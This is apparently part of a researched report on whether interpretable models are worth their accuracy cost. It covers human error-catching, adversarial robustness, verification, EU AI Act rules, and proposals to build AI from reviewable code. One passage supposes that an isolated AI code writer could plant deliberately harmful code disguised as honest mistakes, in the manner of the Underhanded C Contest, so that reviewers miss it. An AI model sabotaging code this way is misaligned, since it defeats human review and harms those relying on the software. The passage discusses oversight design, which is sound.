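*Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) argues against ranking whole families of models by explainability, as DARPA's chart did. Bell and colleagues' education results show how much such a ranking depends on the measure of explainability. The decision tree was 82% accurate and the random forest 87%. A school that chose the tree because trees are supposed to be interpretable would give up 5 percentage points of accuracy. Its staff would also be less likely to know which feature mattered most, since 78% of people named it correctly for the tree, compared with 87% for the forest without SHAP.

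The linear regression was 87% accurate, no worse than the forest, and 94% of its users named the right feature. However, participants rated it the most confusing of the four systems.

Two models from the same family can also be almost equally accurate but differ in how easily people can predict their outputs. This happened with the two-feature and eight-feature apartment models when people could see the weights.

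## Choosing models for safety-relevant systems

An engineer choosing a model for a hospital or a court usually knows how accurate each candidate was on a test set. But the harm a model will do also depends on which mistakes it makes, whether anyone notices them in time, and how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

### Errors that get through

As an invented example, suppose a hospital uses a model to read handwritten doses, and a pharmacist looks over each reading. The hospital can choose between a black box and a less accurate interpretable model:

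| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 readings | 100 (1.0%) | 150 (1.5%) |
| Share of errors the pharmacist catches | 20% | 60% |
| Errors that get through | 80 (0.80%) | 60 (0.60%) |

The last row follows from

undetected error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

The interpretable model makes 50 more errors than the black box, but 20 fewer errors reach patients. This result depends entirely on the assumption that interpretability helps the pharmacist catch mistakes. If the pharmacist caught 20% of errors with either model, 120 of the interpretable model's errors would reach patients. For the interpretable model to match the black box, the pharmacist has to catch 70 of its 150 errors, or about 47%.

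Checking can also introduce errors. If the explanations led the pharmacist to overturn 20 of the model's 9,850 correct readings, the advantage would be gone. The hospital also needs to count dangerous and minor errors separately, because reading 10 milligrams as 70 could kill someone, while reading 70 as 71 probably wouldn't matter.

### Does interpretability help people catch mistakes?

The evidence that users catch more mistakes with an interpretable model is weak. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting an obviously inflated price, unless they got a warning or made their own estimate first. Grote and Buchholz's *Shaking up the dogma* also cites a 2024 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which people using interpretable models became overconfident in obviously wrong predictions.

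Grote and Buchholz don't think such studies settle the matter. The participants had never used the model before, so if too much information overwhelmed them, the problem might fade with practice. Only longer studies could show whether it does.

There is better evidence that interpretability helps engineers find faults before anyone uses a model. Researchers predicted from the apartment model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and from a sparse language model's circuit that it would fail on long lists. An engineer who finds such a fault can fix it or warn users. But these studies did not measure what share of all errors engineers would find this way, so they don't provide a figure like the 60% in the example.

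Fazelpour argues that a less accurate model can still make the person and the model more accurate together, if the model is right where the person tends to be wrong or if the person learns when to overrule it. Conversely, an update can raise a model's overall accuracy but make joint decisions worse by adding errors in cases where users had good reason to trust the old version. Keeping the new version consistent with what users have learned may then make the model somewhat less accurate but still improve the final decisions. Simplicity doesn't guarantee this benefit. Fazelpour cites one study in which people lost trust in predictions after learning that they came from a simple decision tree. A hospital would have to test its own staff with the models it is considering.

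### Attacks and unfamiliar inputs

An *adversarial input* is one that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) tested whether an interpretable model resists such changes better than a black box. Their models take a clip of film music and predict ratings for eight emotional qualities, such as sadness and tension.

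The interpretable model is a concept bottleneck model. It predicts seven musical properties, including melodiousness and dissonance, then calculates each emotion as a weighted sum of them. One of the two black boxes has the same layers, but Hoedt and colleagues trained it without the labels for musical properties. They also trained a second version of each black box partly on altered clips, a standard defence called *adversarial training*.

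To attack a model, a program works out which way to move each input value to increase the model's error. It moves every value a tiny step in that direction and repeats this up to 1,000 times, never letting a value drift more than 0.001 from the original. Before any attack, the models' predictions had these average correlations with the true ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Correlation |
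|---|---|
| Ordinary black box | 0.73 |
| Black box with the bottleneck's layers | 0.70 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.67 |
| Ordinary black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 |
| Black box with the bottleneck's layers, adversarially trained | 0.66 |

The attack increased the errors of both ordinarily trained black-box models far more than those of the concept bottleneck model, which did about as well as the adversarially trained networks. In these results, using concept labels lowered the correlation by 0.03 but made the model much more robust to the attack.

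The labels may not fully explain the advantage, because they came with a collection of 5,000 clips, while the black boxes learned from only 360, and the extra music may have helped too. The significance test also seems to treat 360 results as independent, although they come from about 36 test clips and ten training runs. Hoedt and colleagues point out that they tested only one interpretable model on one task. Interpretable networks aren't always robust, either, since faint JPEG artifacts could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons between images.

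Handwritten digits would suit a repeat of this experiment. Li and colleagues' networks with and without prototypes were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, so a difference in accuracy under attack would be easy to interpret.

Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem because they can differ from the training data much more than inputs an attacker has slightly altered. When researchers removed part of a table from training, additive models usually lost less accuracy on that part than a black box did, but on two tables they did far worse than the black box. With any model, rejecting inputs far from the training data would reduce this risk.

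### Verifying some decisions and passing on the rest

An engineer may not need to understand a whole model if a program can prove something about most of its decisions. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon built a system for yes/no decisions that combines a large neural network with one or more very small ones. The system outputs "yes" if any of the networks does.

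Each small network can be converted into a kind of flow chart of yes/no questions, called a reduced ordered binary decision diagram. A program can then check whether a property holds for every possible input. For example, it might prove that changing an applicant's sex never changes a small network's "yes". Since the large network can't override that "yes", the guarantee holds for the whole system's decision.

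This method is practical only for very small networks. Converting a network with ten hidden units took 0.018 seconds with five inputs, 102.5 seconds with 20, and 2,693 seconds (about 45 minutes) with 25. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the method is far from able to verify a network that takes the whole image as input.

Brassart and Simon tested the system on four tables. They measured performance by *F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

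| Table | Large network alone, F1 | Combined system, F1 | "Yes" decisions a small network could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 75% |
| Diabetes | 0.73 | 0.72 | 87% |
| Titanic (survival) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Adult (income) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 94% |

The last column is for systems with one small network; the figures for systems with three were between 87% and 97%. The F1 scores come from systems with three small networks, trained with slightly different settings. Brassart and Simon write that they did not sacrifice accuracy, but the combined system scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower on three of the four tables.

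A verified decision can still be wrong. On the Adult table, the single small network labeled 26% of the people whose true label was "no" as "yes", and the large network could not correct these errors. The guarantee also covers only "yes" decisions. If "yes" means approving a loan, a rejected applicant has no proof that the decision didn't depend on sex.

Brassart and Simon propose passing the unverified decisions to a person. Reviewers would have fewer cases to check and could spend longer on each, so they might catch a larger share of errors. However, Brassart and Simon did not test this with human reviewers, so nobody knows how many errors they would catch.

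### Should high-stakes uses require interpretable models?

Rudin's 2019 essay suggested two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

According to Fazelpour's summary, the philosopher Alex London argues that reliable decisions matter more than explanations in medicine, and that hospitals can often get the benefits people expect from interpretability in other ways. For instance, a hospital can check that a model is safe by testing its accuracy on data from many different groups of patients.

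Withholding a more accurate model can harm people. Suppose 1,000 of the people in a screening programme have cancer, and an interpretable model finds 87% of the cancers while a black box finds 90%. Choosing the interpretable model would mean that 30 more people get a late diagnosis.

These positions conflict mainly over cases where the interpretable model does worse on tests. Rudin's stricter rule applies only when the interpretable model is equally good, and in that case London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box. Even when the interpretable model does worse, the estimate of 30 extra missed cancers holds only if nobody checks the model's answers. Fazelpour objects that London compares models on their own, although doctors usually make the final decision and might make more correct diagnoses with a model they understand better.

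The right choice of model may also depend on the kind of decision. Babic and colleagues, whom Fazelpour cites, suggest that accuracy may come first in diagnosis, while interpretability should come first when an institution allocates scarce resources. People who are refused a resource can reasonably want to know that the procedure was fair, and a more accurate prediction doesn't show that it was.

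### Is the trade-off ethical or factual?

Grote and Buchholz argue that facts about the task can often settle how much accuracy to give up, while many philosophers hold that only a moral judgment can. On Grote and Buchholz's definition, a trade-off exists only if it is impossible to have both goods in full and the choice between them is hard, meaning that each option is better in some respect and neither is clearly better overall.

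When each column of a table means something on its own, an interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box, so the first condition may fail. One example is Rudin's short list of rules for predicting reoffending, although the score whose accuracy it matched was a black box because it was secret, not because it was complicated.

Grote and Buchholz use AlphaFold, a black box that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of the second condition failing. They see no hard choice here because scientists want the most accurate predictions they can get, and understanding how proteins fold can wait. Researchers also treat AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses to test in a laboratory, whereas a doctor reading a scan often has no such test. In terms of the dose example, laboratory tests give researchers a good way to catch errors without understanding the model.

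Facts can shrink the disagreement. If a trial showed that doctors missed fewer cancers with the interpretable model, both sides would choose it. But if the trial also showed more unnecessary biopsies, someone would have to decide how many biopsies are worth one cancer found early, and no further measurement of the models could answer that. Grote and Buchholz accept that some cases may have no purely factual solution. They leave out *foundation models*, the general models behind today's chatbots, because it is hard to say what accuracy means for a model trained on much of the internet.

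The answer also depends on what "interpretable" means. In separate work on healthcare, Grote distinguishes *strong* interpretability, which requires a simple model, from *moderate* interpretability, which adds readable parts to a neural network. He warns that the strong kind may not be feasible in medicine. On the digits, using a decision tree ten questions deep lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, while adding prototypes to a network lowered it by almost nothing. A rule requiring "interpretable" models would therefore have very different effects depending on which kind it required. The digit results can't show how much accuracy either kind would lose on medical scans, or how many deaths would result from losing a point of accuracy.

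### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, takes neither side. Among the uses it classes as high-risk are scoring people's credit, sorting job applications and some predictions of reoffending. Three of its requirements for these systems affect the choice of model:

- *Transparency* (Article 13). A system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", where deployers are the organisations that use it.
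- *Human oversight* (Article 14). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and override or stop it. The article also warns about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- *Accuracy and robustness* (Article 15). A system must be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. It must also have suitable protection against attacks, including adversarial inputs.

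None of these articles requires an interpretable model, meaning one whose form a person can follow. A company can try to comply with a black box, good instructions and post hoc explanations. The Act also sets no minimum for accuracy or for the share of errors that overseers must catch. Fazelpour points out that many policies require human oversight, but that the standard documents describing AI systems record little about how well people and models work together, so an auditor can't tell whether the oversight works.

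Companies don't have to meet these requirements yet, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone them. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for high-risk AI built into products that EU law already regulates apply from August 2028. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stay the same. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

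A different transparency rule, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not to explain how the system works.

The delay hasn't satisfied critics who think the Act demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.

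### Narrow models for dangerous jobs

The arguments so far concern models that do a single task. The most advanced AI systems do many, and nobody can yet build one that people fully understand. One response is not to use such systems for tasks where mistakes are dangerous.

Logan Riggs, who trained the tensor transformers, proposes using narrow interpretable models in banks, electrical grids and hospitals, and general black boxes where little is at stake or a computer can check the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof. The narrow models can be small. Networks for medical images typically have 10 million to 150 million parameters, so a company might be able to afford ten times the usual training cost if customers would pay for a model they could check.

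Riggs adds that once a safer product exists, lawmakers can require it. In 1987 the American College of Radiology began offering voluntary accreditation for mammogram quality. Only half of the providers applied, and half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992. After seven people died from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, US regulators required tamper-evident packaging within two months. This was possible because manufacturers already knew how to make it. By the same reasoning, a law requiring fully interpretable medical models today would mostly stop hospitals from using AI on images, since nobody could comply.

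Reading digits is a narrow task, so the accuracy of the bilinear and prototype networks gives this proposal some support. But reading digits requires very little knowledge of the world. Planning treatment from a patient's whole history may require knowledge of drugs, diseases and ordinary life, and it isn't clear that a narrow model could do that job at all.

### Building AI from readable code

Gédéon and Segerie, who built the flower recogniser from petal and disk detectors, want to replace most neural networks with ordinary code. A powerful AI system would write the code, and people and other AI systems would review each change before accepting it, as software companies already do. The system that writes the code would still be a black box, so its owners would keep it isolated and release only code that had passed review.

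They offer a rough calculation suggesting that this might be possible. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, about as many as they estimate for macOS. The calculation assumes that a programmer can write any concept in ten lines, but nobody has done this for a petal. Even with small neural networks as detectors, their prototype was 16 points less accurate than an ordinary network.

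Reviewing the code might be harder than writing it. A reader of the proposal brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write harmful code that looks innocent or seems to contain only honest mistakes. If an AI system could do the same, reviewers would have to find almost every bug to be sure of finding the deliberate ones.

The digit results suggest that it is easier to make each line of a model readable than to make the model's mistakes predictable. A reviewer could check every two-pixel test in the smallest logic-gate network and still not know which unusual 7s it would misread. The results are much weaker evidence about whether an AI system could write code with clear, meaningful parts for a harder task.

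### Is an interpretable model too simple to be useful?

Wentworth doubts that readable code or diagrams would help as much as people expect. His example in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The calculations don't use the words that make the diagram look easy to understand. If someone replaced "sprinkler" and "rain" with random letters, the model would give the same answers, and a reader would have to work out what each part stood for. Researchers face the same task with the units of a neural network. Labels can also mislead, as in Batra's digit model, whose "bottom horizontal" concept applied to every 7.

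Some models are both simple enough to interpret and useful. One commenter on Wentworth's post proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful, but another replied that a small readable program for recognising handwritten characters is useful. The second commenter suggested a weaker rule, that such models are too simple for *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that can do most things people can. A third pointed to game engines and epidemic simulators, which are useful and made of understandable parts, though too large for any one person to know completely. However, people designed those programs, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce anything so orderly.

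A model's size also affects whether people can understand it. Another comment on the same post compares a model with five unlabelled parameters to a network with 5,000. The smaller model is easier to understand, but if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody could understand either. Most digit models are near the small end of this range, so they can disprove the universal rule but can't test the weaker version.

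In a later post, *why not just train for interpretability*, Wentworth argues against choosing a readable form in advance. He compares it to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. If the map is wrong, adjusting it at random won't help, and a failed model likewise gives few clues about what the right form would be. One reader gave an example from a language model they had trained on DNA. They had hoped to find one unit for each of two well-known 22-letter patterns, but the model had a group of units for them, each active at a single position, which the reader could not have guessed beforehand.

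A member of the sparse transformer team replied that rough guesses can still help. Limiting how many features are active at once is crude, but it produces features that are easier to understand than single units. Limiting the connections as well made the circuits much simpler. On this view, researchers can add one restriction at a time and keep those that help.

Another reader argued that a light restriction leaves a model almost as messy as before, while a heavy one severely limits it. For example, sparse weights make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The team member thought this figure was pessimistic because the researchers had hardly tried to make their program fast, and added that the method could be valuable without matching the leading models. An interpretable model as capable as GPT-3 would be far behind today's systems, but researchers could study it to learn how language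 models work.

Digits are an unusually easy case for Wentworth's objection because people already know that digits are made of strokes and loops and can build that knowledge into a model. Even so, ordinary training sometimes failed to find good readable models that existed. For most of what a general AI system has to know, nobody has a list of the right parts to start from.
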